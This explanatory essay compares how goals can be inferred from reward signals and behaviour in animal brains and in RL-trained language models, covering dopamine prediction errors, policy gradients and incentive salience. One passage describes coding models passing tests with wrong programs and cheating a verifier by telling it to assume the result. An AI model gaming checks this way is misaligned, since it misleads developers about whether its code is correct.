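# Reading a system's goals from its reward signals and from its behavior, in brains and in trained AI

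## Reward signals, rewarded outcomes and goals

Reinforcement learning is learning by trial and error from a reward signal, a quantity that arrives after some actions and makes those actions more likely to recur. Psychologists developed the idea by studying animals, computer scientists turned it into algorithms, and neuroscientists then found brain activity that closely resembles one term in those algorithms. Engineers now use methods from the same family to train AI systems, including the language models behind chatbots and coding assistants. Researchers in both neuroscience and AI disagree about whether the signal that trains a system also shows what the system wants. A goal is an outcome that a system chooses its actions to bring about. Nobody can observe a goal directly, so the disagreement is largely about what counts as evidence of one.

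When a hungry rat in a cage presses a lever, a food pellet drops into a tray with a click. The rat eats, neurons in its midbrain release a burst of dopamine (a chemical messenger), and over the following sessions the rat presses more often. The psychologist Edward Thorndike inferred the general rule from cats solving puzzles: actions with pleasant outcomes become more likely, and actions with unpleasant ones less likely. *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* (Dudhabhate and Costa, 2026) treats this "law of effect" as the foundation of reinforcement learning. We can use the law to predict how often the rat will press, but not to determine what it is pressing for.

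A language model learning to write code receives a programming problem and writes a program, which an automated grader runs on inputs with known answers. *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes the conventional scoring, which gives 1 if the program passes every test for that problem and 0 otherwise. A training procedure uses the score to adjust the model, and after many problems the model's programs pass more often. One can ask what the model writes those programs for, but it is less obvious in the model's case that the question has an answer.

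### Four candidate answers

At least four things could be the goal in each case.

| Candidate | Rat at the lever | Coding model |
|---|---|---|
| The reward signal | the burst of dopamine | the score of 1 |
| The rewarded outcome | food in the mouth | a program that passes the tests |
| Something that merely goes along with it | the click of the dispenser | a style of code that has usually passed |
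| The aim of whatever set up the signal | staying alive and having offspring | a program that is correct on every input |

The reward signal and the rewarded outcome are physically separate events, though people often confuse them because "reward" in ordinary English covers both the food and what the food sets off in the brain. An experimenter can produce the burst with an electrode and no food, and Jensen (2023) notes in *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience* that such stimulation can strongly drive learning. Similarly, someone with access to the grader's output could enter a 1 for a program that fails every test, and the training procedure would treat the program as a success.

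The rat's goal could also be the click that comes with every pellet. A rat that worked for the click would earn as much food, and as many bursts, as a rat that worked for the food. A learner that pursues something that accompanies reward, instead of the reward itself, has a proxy goal. Training doesn't correct this as long as the proxy and the reward keep arriving together.

In the last row, "aim" applies only loosely to evolution. Natural selection has no aims, but it favored animals whose brains reinforced eating what helped them survive and reproduce. A sweetener without calories can provide the taste without helping an animal survive. A developer does have an aim, and the gap between that aim and the rewarded outcome causes practical problems. Tests cover only some inputs, so a model can pass them with a program that is wrong on others, as *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct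 Code* (2026) points out. Its remedy is to base the reward on the verdict of a program verifier, software that decides whether a program meets a formal specification on all inputs. But a model can cheat a verifier too, most simply by telling it to assume what the proof should establish. With a reward designed to deal with such cheating, the share of held-out software issues that the model resolved, as judged by tests withheld from it, rose from 59.6% to 72.5%. Choosing a better rewarded outcome evidently helps, but the reward still depends on a specification that may not capture what its writer wanted.

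A finer-grained score does not close the gap between the reward and the developers' aim either. Li and colleagues compared all-or-nothing scoring with partial credit, where a program that passes nine tests out of ten earns 0.9. In their main comparison, the two methods performed nearly equally on problems solved at the first attempt (40.6% with all-or-nothing scoring, 40.9% with partial credit), and all-or-nothing scoring did better when the model had sixteen attempts (57.6% against 55.6%). This is partly because partial credit can reinforce programs that overfit the tests while penalizing nearly correct ones that need a small repair.

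### Dopamine, value and the prediction error

Most of the brain's dopamine comes from neurons in two neighboring regions of the midbrain, the substantia nigra and the ventral tegmental area. Their main targets are the striatum (a deep forebrain structure that helps select actions), the prefrontal cortex, the amygdala and the hippocampus (Özçete, Banerjee and Kaeser, 2024, *Mechanisms of neuromodulatory volume transmission*). The neurons fire in a slow background rhythm of 0.2 to 10 impulses a second. They occasionally fire a faster burst of 3 to 10 impulses, and shared inputs synchronize these bursts across many neurons.

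The anatomy of dopamine neurons suits a broadcast. A macaque has only about 100,000 of them, but each has around 500,000 release sites and so reaches a large share of the 31 million neurons in the striatum. Daw and Tobler (2014), in *Value Learning through Reinforcement*, infer that most target regions receive a similar message, as one would expect if the message were a single number, though the same number may have different effects in different places.

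Which number? The leading theory identifies it with a reward prediction error, the difference between the reward received or newly expected and the reward that was predicted, and recordings of many, though not all, dopamine neurons fit it well. To state the theory exactly takes two definitions. A policy is the mapping from situations to actions that a learner ends up with. The value of a situation, V, is the reward to be expected from that situation onward under a given policy, with later reward counting for less:

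V = expected value of (r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …)

Here r₀ is the reward now, r₁ is the reward one step later, and γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward two steps away counts for 0.81 of its full size. Jensen gives three readings of γ. It can describe the learner's patience, it can stand for the chance that the episode continues for another step, or it can simply make learning less noisy. The last reading fits best with how engineers work, since they usually discount rewards in training but not when they evaluate the result. So γ need not represent a preference of the learner, even though it looks like one.

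Learners do not know the true values and have to estimate them. After each step, temporal-difference learning compares the old estimate with what the step has revealed:

δ = r + γV(next) − V(now)

The temporal-difference error δ is positive when things turn out better than predicted and negative when they turn out worse. The learner then adds a fraction of δ, set by the learning rate, to V(now).

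Suppose a light comes on and juice worth 1 follows. Let γ be 1 and the learning rate 0.5, and let all values start at 0. When the juice arrives, "now" is the light and "next" is the pause between trials, whose value is 0, so the error is 1 − V(light). When the light comes on, "now" is the pause and "next" is the light. No juice has come yet, so r is 0 and the error is V(light).

| Trial | Error at the light | Error at the juice | Value of the light afterwards |
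|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.875 |
| 4 | 0.875 | 0.125 | 0.9375 |

The error at the light does not fade in turn, because the animal cannot predict when the light will come. Daw and Tobler treat the value of the pause as zero for simplicity, and the example does the same. If the juice did not come on trial four, the error at its usual moment would be 0 + 0 − 0.875 = −0.875, and the value of the light would fall to 0.4375.

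The juice is worth 1 on every trial, but by the fourth trial nearly all of the signal has moved to the light. Someone who inferred the animal's goal from when the largest burst occurs would conclude that the goal was juice on the first trial and light on the fourth. That seems wrong, at least if the animal drinks as eagerly as before. On this theory, a burst conveys new information about reward. Daw and Tobler warn for the same reason against saying that dopamine neurons simply encode the size of a reward.

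### How a reward changes a policy

A learner that can predict the result of each available action may use values to choose, picking the action with the highest r + γV(next). It then uses an estimate of future reward every time it chooses. Policy-gradient methods, the usual choice for language models, adjust the policy directly, so the learner can choose actions without using such an estimate.

Developers first pretrain a language model to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a vast body of text. They then train it on examples of instructions and good answers, and after that by reinforcement, using scores from a model of human preferences or from automatic checks such as unit tests. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, notes that today's reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before answering, get large amounts of both kinds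 of reinforcement.

In the reinforcement stage the situation is the prompt and the action is the whole response, as *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) sets it out. Write π(action given situation) for the probability that the model assigns to that response. The policy-gradient update is then

change in parameters ∝ (R − baseline) × gradient of log π(action given situation)

The gradient is the direction in which to change the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its behavior, to make this response more probable. R is the reward, and the baseline is a reference level, often the average reward for the same prompt. The update makes the response more probable if R is above the baseline and less probable if R is below it.

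Li and colleagues had their models write 16 programs for each problem. If four pass, the average score, which serves as the baseline, is 0.25, so each passing program gets a weight of 0.75 and each failing one a weight of −0.25. (One of the two algorithms in their experiments also divides these weights by the spread of the scores, and the other computes each program's baseline from the remaining 15.) If no program passes, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem, which is why engineers find partial credit attractive. The weights are also zero if all 16 pass. Adding ten points to every score would not change any weight. Only a score's distance from the baseline matters, and it affects only the size and direction of the adjustment, so it is hard to think of the score as an amount of something good that the model receives.

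Jensen shows that a common choice of baseline is the value of the situation, and that the one-step estimate r + γV(next) can replace the full later reward. With both substitutions, the bracket becomes r + γV(next) − V(now), which is δ. If the prediction-error theory is right, the closest counterpart of a dopamine burst in a training run is therefore the bracket, not the raw score. Neuroscientists have proposed a similar division in the striatum, with the upper (dorsal) part holding the policy and the lower (ventral) part holding the values. Both the score and the burst are reward signals in the sense that they drive learning, but the burst already has the prediction subtracted.

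The reward R enters the update as a multiplier after the response is complete. In Lambert's teaching code, the program subtracts the average reward of a batch from each reward, multiplies the result by the log-probability of the response, and passes the product to the optimizer. The network produces its response from the prompt and need not receive R as an input. The essay *Models Don’t “Get Reward”* argues from this fact that reward selects among possible models and does not act as an incentive.

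However, a designer can give a system its reward as an input. Jensen trains a small network to choose between two options that pay off with different, unknown probabilities, and gives it its previous action and previous reward as inputs. Its parameters stay fixed within an episode, but it shifts toward the better option as the payoffs come in because it has learned to use reward as information. Coding models can be an intermediate case. In *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code*, the model works with a live verifier over many turns, so it can learn how well its drafts are doing while it is still writing. A model that has read a great deal about tests and graders in pretraining can also represent them, even if it never receives a score.

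### Two routes to a goal

One way to infer a system's goals is to examine the signal that drives its learning. For a trained AI, anyone with the training code can look up the reward. In a brain, the signal has to be measured with electrodes and chemical sensors, which is slower. The signal helps explain why a behavior exists, since a rat would not be pressing the lever if pellets had never reinforced it. But learning strengthens whatever led to a high reward, and during training the pellet, the click, the dopamine burst and the nourishment all occurred together. Knowing the signal therefore does not show which of these the rat is pursuing.

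The other method is to separate things that normally occur together and watch what the system does. An experimenter can let the lever produce the click without the pellet, or feed the rat until it is full, and see whether it keeps pressing. A developer can give the model a problem whose tests contain a mistake, so that a correct program fails, and see which program the model writes.

In a simulation by Jensen, several artificial agents learned to cross a grid to a rewarded square. After 40 episodes, Jensen moved the reward to a different square and attached a small penalty to the old one. One agent planned its path with a learned map of the grid, and another stored, for each square, which squares it tended to visit afterwards. Given the new rewards, both changed course quickly. A third agent had learned only a value for each square by the temporal-difference rule and had no comparable way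 to adapt. All three had learned from the same original reward, so someone who looked only at that reward would have ascribed the same goal to each and missed that only the first two could quickly redirect their actions when the outcome's worth changed.

Observing behavior also has limits. A rat that ignores the click and goes for the pellet is not working for the click alone, but it may still be after the taste, the calories or the dopamine burst.

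## What dopamine neurons report

Whether a rat could be pressing a lever for the dopamine burst itself depends partly on what the burst reports. According to the prediction-error theory, which came out of work with monkeys, it reports an error in predicting reward. *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* (Schultz, Dayan and Montague, 1997) reviewed about a decade of recordings from single dopamine neurons and matched them to the temporal-difference error. In one task, a monkey had to touch a lever after a small light came on, and then received a drop of juice. At first the neurons fired a burst just after the juice. After several days of training, the monkey reached for the lever as soon as the light appeared. The burst now came at the light, and the juice no longer produced one. If the monkey made a mistake and got no juice, firing fell below its background rate when the juice was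 due, even though that was more than a second after the light and nothing in between marked the time.

When the experimenters delivered a fully predicted drop of juice half a second early or late, the neurons again fired a burst when it arrived. Their firing dipped at the usual time only if the juice was late. Between 55 and 80% of the neurons showed the responses the theory describes. Even these neurons did not always fit the theory, since new stimuli unconnected to reward also set off bursts the first few times they were presented.

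The neurons responded the same way to a morsel of apple and a drop of juice. Schultz and colleagues worried that a learner with only this signal might learn to approach food when it was thirsty. They inferred that other brain structures must identify the reward. So even if the theory is right, an observer can tell from a burst of firing that something went better than predicted, but not what it was.

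### Blocking, and how to undo it

Recordings can show that bursts accompany learning, but not that they cause it. The best-known test of whether they do uses blocking, which Leon Kamin discovered in rats in the late 1960s. A rat first learns that a light predicts food. The experimenter then presents the light and a sound together, followed by the same food. When the sound later comes on alone, the rat behaves as if the sound predicted nothing, even though food had always followed it before.

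Pairing a cue with food is therefore not enough for learning. The prediction-error explanation is that the values of the two cues add up to a single prediction. If the food is worth 1, the light already has a value of 1 and the sound starts at 0, the prediction is 1 + 0. The error is then 0, so the sound's value stays at 0. If dopamine carries the error, an artificial burst of dopamine at the moment of the food should let the rat learn about the sound.

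Steinberg, Keiflin and colleagues (2013) tried this in *A Causal Link Between Prediction Errors, Dopamine Neurons and Learning*, with the roles of light and sound swapped. Their rats first earned sugar water by entering a port while a sound played. In the second phase, a light accompanied the sound, and the sugar water stayed the same. Whenever the sugar water arrived in this phase, the researchers activated dopamine neurons for one second using optogenetics, which makes chosen neurons respond to laser light. One comparison group received the same stimulation between trials. In another, the rats' dopamine neurons did not respond to the laser.

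When the light came on alone, without sugar, the stimulated rats spent more time in the port on the first test trial than either comparison group. The difference did not last, and it narrowly missed statistical significance when averaged over three trials. In a second experiment, the researchers replaced the sugar with plain water. The comparison rats soon lost interest, but rats that received stimulation with the water largely kept coming. A day later, with the laser off, these rats still reached the port faster than the others.

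Steinberg and colleagues tested whether the stimulation made the sugar better, since that would also produce a prediction error. They stimulated rats while the rats drank one of two flavored sugar solutions that they liked equally, and the rats' preference did not change. The burst had apparently changed what the light led the rats to do without making the sugar more attractive.

That interpretation is still disputed. *Recent advances in understanding the role of phasic dopamine activity* describes an experiment in which one picture preceded juice and another preceded the same juice with dopamine stimulation added. Within 20 to 25 repetitions, the monkeys came to choose the second picture, as if stimulation had added value. However, in *Dopamine transients do not act as model-free prediction errors during associative learning*, Sharpe, Batchelor and colleagues (2020) found in three experiments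 with rats that cues preceding an artificial burst gained no value of their own, although the rats did learn which events followed the cues. Artificial bursts clearly help animals learn, but it is less clear whether the animals learn that a cue is good or only what comes after it.

### Learning forward or backward

In the prediction-error theory, an animal learns forward, by predicting reward from a cue and then correcting the prediction. *Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations* (Jeong, Taylor and colleagues, 2022) proposes that it learns backward. When the animal receives something meaningful, such as sugar, it searches its memory for what came before. Suppose a tone came before 90% of sugar deliveries, but before only 20% of moments picked at random. The difference, 0.7, is evidence that the tone causes the sugar. The model then uses Bayes' rule and the overall rates of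 tones and sugar to calculate how often sugar follows a tone. In this model, dopamine carries a quantity called the adjusted net contingency for causal relations (ANCCR), which marks the current event as one whose causes are worth learning.

Jeong and colleagues measured dopamine in the nucleus accumbens, the part of the ventral striatum where the prediction-error theory had the strongest support, and ran eleven tests for which the two models made different predictions. In the simplest, mice new to experiments received drops of sugar water at random times, every 12 seconds on average. A prediction error should be largest at first and then shrink a little as the mice come to expect sugar in that place. Instead, the dopamine response grew in every mouse. The mice licked eagerly from the first drop, so slowness in learning that sugar was good probably doesn't explain the increase.

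Jeong and colleagues also lengthened the delay between a tone and the sugar from 3 to 9 seconds. The mice soon adjusted their licking, but their dopamine response to the tone did not shrink, although it should have if later reward counts for less. All eleven results favored ANCCR over the standard versions of temporal-difference learning. The researchers conceded that they could not rule out every version, because temporal-difference learning does not specify how an animal divides its experience into situations.

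Qian, Burrell and colleagues (2025), in *Prospective contingency explains behavior and dopamine signals during associative learning*, based their reply on that gap. They taught mice that one odor, A, meant a 75% chance of water. They then added water to trials that had been blank. For some mice the added water came without warning, and for others it followed a new odor, C. Both groups got the same number of rewards.

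| Condition | Chance of water after odor A | Chance of water on other trials | Licking at odor A | Dopamine response to odor A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original training | 0.75 | 0 | strong | strong |
| Extra water, no warning | 0.75 | 0.5 | fell | fell |
| Extra water after odor C | 0.75 | 0.5 | did not fall | fell less |

A simple measure of contingency, the first chance minus the second, drops from 0.75 to 0.25 in both groups, so it cannot explain why the mice behaved differently. ANCCR has the same problem because it starts by calculating how often odor A came before water, which is nearly the same for both groups. Qian and colleagues tried about 21,000 combinations of ANCCR's settings and found none that reproduced the results.

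Temporal-difference learning can explain them through the value of the wait between trials. The burst at odor A reflects how much the odor raises expected value above its level just before. If water can arrive at any time without warning, waiting already has a high value, so the odor adds less. Waiting is worth less if odor C must come first, because the extra water is always a little further off, and odor A then adds more.

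But only some versions of the theory gave the right pattern. A version that assigned no value to the wait predicted no change in either group, and one in which the mouse timed the wait perfectly predicted a similar drop in both. The best version assumed that a mouse is unsure how far into the wait it is but grows more confident over time that the next trial is near.

Vijay Namboodiri, who leads the group behind ANCCR, considers this freedom the theory's main weakness. In The Transmitter's *Dopamine and the need for alternative theories*, Namboodiri argues that researchers can adjust the situations until the theory fits almost anything. In Namboodiri's view, a success for any version then counts for the whole family, while a failure counts only against that version. The complaint is fair, but Qian and colleagues have a partial answer. They trained small neural networks on the same odors and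 rewards, using only the temporal-difference error, and the networks developed much the same representation of the wait, although no one had built it in.

The Transmitter's *Does a new theory of dopamine replace the classic model?* cites a 2020 experiment in which mice moved through a virtual corridor toward a reward. Dopamine briefly rose when the experimenters suddenly teleported a mouse closer to the reward, and briefly fell when they moved it further away. Such a signal tracks changes in value, as the term γV(next) − V(now) requires, and ANCCR does not naturally produce it.

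*Reward-learning algorithm hardwired into dopamine circuit* (Mesa, 2026) describes an October 2025 preprint by Campbell and colleagues, who trained mice by following an odor with direct stimulation of dopamine fibers instead of water. D1 medium spiny neurons, which are in the striatum, responded increasingly to the odor, much as they do when an odor predicts water. When the researchers stimulated these neurons directly, dopamine neurons fired a burst and then went quiet. A circuit that passes a signal on at once and subtracts the same signal a moment later computes the difference between the present and the recent past. If the signal is value, that difference is close to a temporal-difference error. The circuit worked this way even in mice that had learned nothing in the experiment.

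Namboodiri told Mesa that the finding does not fully rule out ANCCR, which also compares the current state with the previous one. Kauê Costa, another outside researcher, noted that the team had measured facial expressions, not choices. The teleport experiment, the odor experiment and the circuit study all came from Naoshige Uchida's laboratory at Harvard, but they used quite different methods, and together they make a good case that dopamine in the nucleus accumbens carries something close to a temporal-difference error. The growing response to unpredicted sugar is still hard to reconcile with that view.

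### Errors about other things than reward

Researchers also disagree about what the errors concern. In *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains*, Costa, Shimbo and colleagues (2025) presented rats with pairs of neutral cues, A followed by B and C followed by D, with no food involved. All four cues triggered dopamine release at first. The responses declined with repetition, faster and further for B and D, which the rats could predict, than for A and C. When the researchers reversed the order, so that the rats could no longer predict B and D, the responses to those cues returned at once. Dopamine therefore seems to signal surprise about events that have no value to the animal as well as surprise about reward, in which case a burst does not show that something good has happened.

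Some accounts tie dopamine less closely to reward. The Transmitter's *Reconstructing dopamine's link to reward* describes work by Luke Coddington and Joshua Dudman, who propose that dopamine sets how fast an animal learns rather than supplying the error it learns from. They point out that trained animals usually still show a clear, though smaller, dopamine response to expected rewards, whereas the classical theory predicts none. Their model treats this response as a learning rate, which falls as the animal nears a good solution. Greenstreet and colleagues (2025) found dopamine signals in the tail (rear) of the striatum that encode "action prediction errors". These errors arise when an animal's movement differs from what was predictable, and they carry no information about value. Other dopamine signals in the same region respond to threats.

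These accounts may be true of different neurons. Dudhabhate and Costa place the clearest reward prediction errors in the pathway from the ventral tegmental area to the ventral striatum, and they expect the field either to improve the temporal-difference theory substantially or to abandon it. Under all the accounts described so far, dopamine has a role in learning, and the size of a burst does not measure how much the animal wants something. A different theory, incentive salience, does link dopamine to how strongly a reward or its cue attracts the animal. Of the learning accounts, the classical theory gives the most support for reading goals from dopamine, because it at least ties the signal to reward. We can therefore assume it is correct and consider what pursuing the signal would involve.

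### What pursuing the errors would amount to

Suppose an animal chose its actions to collect as much prediction error as possible, with later errors counting for less in the same way as later rewards. Over an episode of T steps it would collect

δ₀ + γδ₁ + γ²δ₂ + … + γᵀ⁻¹δ_(T−1)

Each error has the form r + γV(next) − V(now). The first one therefore contains +γV(s₁), where s₁ is the situation after one step. The second error contains −V(s₁), which becomes −γV(s₁) after discounting, and the two cancel. The same happens to the value of every later situation except the last. What remains is

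discounted sum of errors = discounted sum of rewards + γᵀV(end) − V(start)

If the final situation has a value of zero, the errors add up to the discounted sum of rewards (the discounted return) minus the value of the starting situation. The intermediate values cancel only if values stay fixed during the episode, since otherwise the V(s₁) in the first error would differ from the V(s₁) in the second.

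For example, a rat stands at a junction with a value of 0.5, and γ is 0.9. The left arm leads to a spot with a value of 0.8 and then to a reward of 1. The right arm leads to a spot with a value of 0.1 and then to a reward of 0.5.

| Arm | First error | Second error | Discounted sum of errors | Discounted return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0.72 − 0.5 = 0.22 | 1 − 0.8 = 0.2 | 0.40 | 0.90 |
| Right | 0.09 − 0.5 = −0.41 | 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 | −0.05 | 0.45 |

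In both rows the sum of errors is the return minus 0.5. The rat cannot change the 0.5 by choosing an arm, so the left arm is better by 0.45 whether the rat is trying to maximize reward or the sum of errors. As long as values stay fixed, nobody could tell from its choices which goal it has. This is also why Schultz and colleagues could suggest a simple strategy for the brain of taking actions that go with increases in dopamine and avoiding those that go with decreases. An animal that followed this rule would get more reward without needing to have dopamine as its goal.

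The equivalence no longer holds when the animal learns. Each error at the juice moves the light's value by a fixed fraction of the error, so the errors cannot add up to more than the total change in value divided by that fraction. In the earlier example, the errors started at 1 and halved on every trial, so their sum never passes 2, even after a thousand trials in which the monkey drinks a thousand drops of juice.

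The burst at the light lasts longer because nothing predicts the light. But if the monkey also learns what to expect between trials, every moment without a light is slightly worse than predicted, and these small negative errors offset the bursts. Once all values are correct, the average error in any situation is zero, by the definition of value. This is true in both rich and poor environments, provided the animal knows its surroundings well.

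So although prediction errors are useful for guiding action, an animal that pursued them as a goal and could foresee its own learning would have little lasting reason to prefer a reliable supply of juice to none. Giving up the juice would cause dips only until its expectations fell, and it would do better to look for places it had underestimated. But trained monkeys keep working for juice that no longer sets off a burst. Their behavior fits the goal of getting juice better than the goal of pursuing prediction errors, though it could also fit a habit, or an animal that pursues errors without considering how its expectations will change.

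### Drugs and an error that never fades

Addictive drugs might be an exception. Cocaine and amphetamine chemically prolong dopamine's effect on the neurons that receive it, whether or not the animal expected the dose. Redish built a model of addiction on this idea in 2004. According to *Dopaminergic Modulation of Synaptic Plasticity, Its Role in Neuropsychiatric Disorders*, the model starts from an ordinary temporal-difference error, which stops driving learning once the prediction matches the reward. For drugs, Redish added an amount of error, D, that no prediction can cancel, so the error after a dose never falls below D.

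If D is 0.2 and the learning rate is 0.5, each dose raises the value of whatever led to the drug by at least 0.1, so that value grows without limit. After a hundred doses it has grown by at least 10, while the value of a light that predicts juice worth 1 never exceeds 1. The model could explain why some people keep taking a drug even when it does great harm to the rest of their lives. It also describes a case where the argument from fading errors fails, because an animal that pursued prediction errors could keep getting them from the drug indefinitely.

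*Disordered gambling* cites recordings that support Redish's model. In animals that gave themselves cocaine, dopamine rose both at the cue and at the drug itself, as the model requires. Tests in humans have been less clear. *Disordered gambling* also objects that the model explains addiction by an effect only drugs have, which leaves gambling unexplained, since a win does not chemically force dopamine up.

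Blocking provides a sharper test. If a dose of cocaine always produces a positive error, a new cue presented alongside an old one should always gain value, however well the old cue predicts the drug, so blocking should never occur. Panlilio, Thorndike and Schindler (2007) tested this prediction in *Blocking of conditioning to a cocaine-paired stimulus* and found that an established cue for cocaine blocked learning about a new one, just as a cue for food does.

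This result and the experiment by Steinberg and colleagues, where artificial dopamine overcame blocking, are both consistent with a learning signal that animals can come to predict even when its source is artificial. Steinberg's rats had never received the stimulation with sugar until the second cue appeared, so it surprised them. In a blocking experiment with cocaine, the drug is present from the start, so the animal has time to learn to expect it. Unblocking shows that extra dopamine can cause learning, but not that the same extra amount would keep doing so indefinitely.

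Redish's model also has trouble explaining how addiction develops. *Imbalanced Decision Hierarchy in Addicts Emerging from Drug-Hijacked Dopamine Spiraling Circuit* notes that animals start to ignore a drug's harmful consequences only after long use, whereas earlier computational models predicted that punishment right after the drug would have no effect even at the beginning. In the paper's own model, the brain makes decisions at several levels. An abstract level controls drug-seeking early on and can still learn that the drug is not worth the punishment, while lower levels gradually develop a strong preference for the drug. This model also allows for blocking.

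Even if Redish had been right about cocaine, dopamine would not have been the simulated drug user's goal. The model contains a value for taking the drug, which the persistent prediction error inflates, but it does not represent dopamine as an outcome to aim for. The model would explain why the user keeps choosing the drug, but someone who inferred the goal from the signal would wrongly conclude that the user wants dopamine.

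## Wanting and liking

In the 1980s, before the prediction-error theory, the leading view was that dopamine produces pleasure. This would make dopamine a fair guide to an animal's goals, since animals usually pursue what they enjoy. Roy Wise and colleagues developed the best-known version of this view from experiments with drugs that block dopamine receptors. Animals on these drugs worked less for food, and clumsiness alone could not explain the change. Wise concluded that the drugs removed the pleasure of food and of the cues for it. He later withdrew the claim, as Berridge and Robinson (1998) note in *What is the role of dopamine in reward*, but by then journalists and many neuroscientists had adopted it.

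The experiments had measured pursuit and inferred pleasure from it. A rat that stops pressing a lever may have stopped enjoying the food, or it may still enjoy the food as much but no longer be motivated to get it. Lever presses, meal sizes and choices look the same in both cases. To test Wise's idea, researchers needed a measure of pleasure that did not require the animal to seek anything.

### Reading pleasure from a rat's face

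Berridge and Robinson used a measure called taste reactivity. A researcher infuses a liquid through a thin tube into a rat's mouth, so the rat tastes it without having to approach or choose it. They infused one milliliter over a minute, filmed the rat's face from below through a transparent floor, and scored the video in slow motion. Sugar makes rats stick out their tongues rhythmically or sideways and lick their paws. Bitter quinine makes them gape, rub their chins and flail their forelimbs. The scorers treated some movements, such as letting the liquid drip out, as neutral. Newborn humans, apes and monkeys make related faces at sweet and bitter tastes.

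Rats' facial reactions to tastes are more than a fixed response to a chemical. Morphine and sedatives such as diazepam make rats eat more and also increase their positive reactions to sweet tastes. Berridge and Robinson use "liking" to mean an evaluation in the brain that typically produces conscious pleasure but can occur without it. Rats can't report what they feel, and their facial reactions are at most evidence of this evaluation.

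### Taking dopamine away and adding it

In an earlier study, Berridge and Robinson's group destroyed about 85% of the dopamine in rats' dorsal striatum without changing the rats' facial reactions. Critics could reply that the remaining 15% was enough for pleasure. For the 1998 study, Berridge and Robinson injected 28 rats with a toxin that kills dopamine neurons. They analyzed the 12 survivors that refused all food throughout the tests and had to be tube-fed to stay alive.

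| Rats | Average loss in dorsal striatum | Average loss in nucleus accumbens |
|---|---|---|
| All twelve | 90% | 74% |
| The eight with the largest dorsal loss | 98.8% | 85% |
| Three of those eight | 99.8% | 99% |

These rats would have starved with a full dish in front of them, but they reacted to sugar as healthy rats did, and more strongly to a concentrated solution than to a weak one. The eight rats with the largest dorsal loss made more positive reactions than the healthy rats, averaging 5.9 against 3.3. Only three rats had near-total loss in both regions, which is a small sample on which to base a theory, but their reactions to sugar were no weaker than those of the healthy rats.

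Berridge and Robinson also tested whether the faces were only brainstem reflexes. Rats still gape and lick after surgeons disconnect the brainstem from the forebrain, but they no longer change their reactions to a taste that is followed by illness. The researchers therefore gave eight of their dopamine-depleted rats a new sweet drink three times, each time followed by an injection that made them ill. The rats came to gape at the drink, as healthy rats did, so the forebrain was still controlling their faces. The result also counts against the view that all learning about reward needs dopamine, though it left open whether such rats could learn that a taste had become better.

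Dopamine loss impairs movement, which could also explain why the rats refused to eat. But such rats can walk, chew and swallow under some conditions, and their mouths and paws moved normally in the taste tests. Berridge and Robinson concluded that the rats had lost the motivation to get food but could still enjoy it.

The opposite manipulation supports the same conclusion. Electrical stimulation of the lateral hypothalamus, which activates dopamine neurons among others, makes rats eat avidly. Berridge and Valenstein found that it did not increase positive reactions to taste and, if anything, increased signs of disgust. Because the current also reaches many other systems, this experiment alone cannot show that dopamine is responsible. *Reconceptualizing anhedonia* reviews studies that altered dopamine more specifically. Raising dopamine made rats run faster toward sweet food, eat more and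 work harder for it, and lowering dopamine had the opposite effects. Neither change reliably altered their liking reactions.

*The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (Robinson and Berridge, 2024) cites several studies in which suppressing dopamine reduced how much people said they wanted rewards, including drugs, but not how much they said they liked them. Parkinson's disease destroys dopamine neurons and often leaves patients apathetic, but even apathetic patients gave normal liking ratings to sugar and to chocolate and vanilla milkshakes. Scoring rats' facial reactions and asking people for ratings have different weaknesses, so the agreement between their results is good evidence that dopamine is not needed for ordinary pleasure in food. Some prominent addiction researchers still write as though less dopamine meant less pleasure.

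### What "wanting" means

The depleted rats had lost what Berridge and Robinson call incentive salience, or "wanting" in quotation marks. It is the pull that a reward, or a cue for it, exerts on an animal. A cue with incentive salience grabs the animal's attention, draws the animal toward it, and can set off a burst of effort to get the reward. Berridge and Robinson use the quotation marks because this process can drive behavior without conscious desire. In a passage quoted in *Neurobiological underpinnings of reward anticipation*, Berridge adds that "wanting" need not involve a conscious goal.

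Someone with a considered desire to stop smoking has an outcome in mind, expects it to make life better, and can plan for it. The same person may feel drawn to a packet of cigarettes on the table without expecting to enjoy one. *The neurophysiological Behavioral Perspective Model of consumer choice* distinguishes ordinary wanting, which can take the form "I desire that…", from "wanting", which depends more on cues than on the person's goals.

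Zhang, Berridge and colleagues (2009), in *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience*, use terms from economics to distinguish wanting from liking. Predicted utility is how good someone expects a reward to be, remembered utility is how good they remember it being, and experienced utility is how good it is when they get it. Decision utility is how strongly they pursue it. They define "wanting" as decision utility triggered by a cue, which can rise while the other three stay the same. They call this an irrational want, and they think addiction produces many of them because repeated drug use can make the dopamine system react more strongly to drug cues for months or years.

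### How bodily state enters the formula

An earlier model had equated the "wanting" of a cue with its learned value, V. Zhang and colleagues objected that V changes only through new experience with the reward, whereas the smell of food can become more attractive as soon as an animal is hungry. They kept the learned quantities and added a factor κ (kappa) for the current state of the body and brain. There are two versions:

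"wanting" = κr + γV(next)

"wanting" = r + log κ + γV(next)

Here r is the learned worth of the reward that the cue predicts. When the animal is in the same state as during training, κ is 1, log κ is 0, and both versions reduce to ordinary learned value. Hunger, a salt deficiency or a dose of amphetamine raises κ above 1, and fullness lowers it toward 0. Each appetite has its own κ, because otherwise a salt deficiency would also increase a rat's attraction to cues for sugar.

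The multiplying version works when a cue goes from neutral to attractive or back, but not when a repellent cue becomes attractive. Suppose a rat has learned to dislike three salt solutions, disliking the saltier ones more, and then becomes salt-deficient. Nothing of value follows the taste, so V(next) is 0. Let κ be 55, whose natural logarithm is about 4.

| Solution | Learned worth | Multiplied by 55 | Multiplied by −1 | With log κ added |
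|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | −1 | −55 | 1 | 3 |
| Strong | −2 | −110 | 2 | 2 |
| Very strong | −3 | −165 | 3 | 1 |

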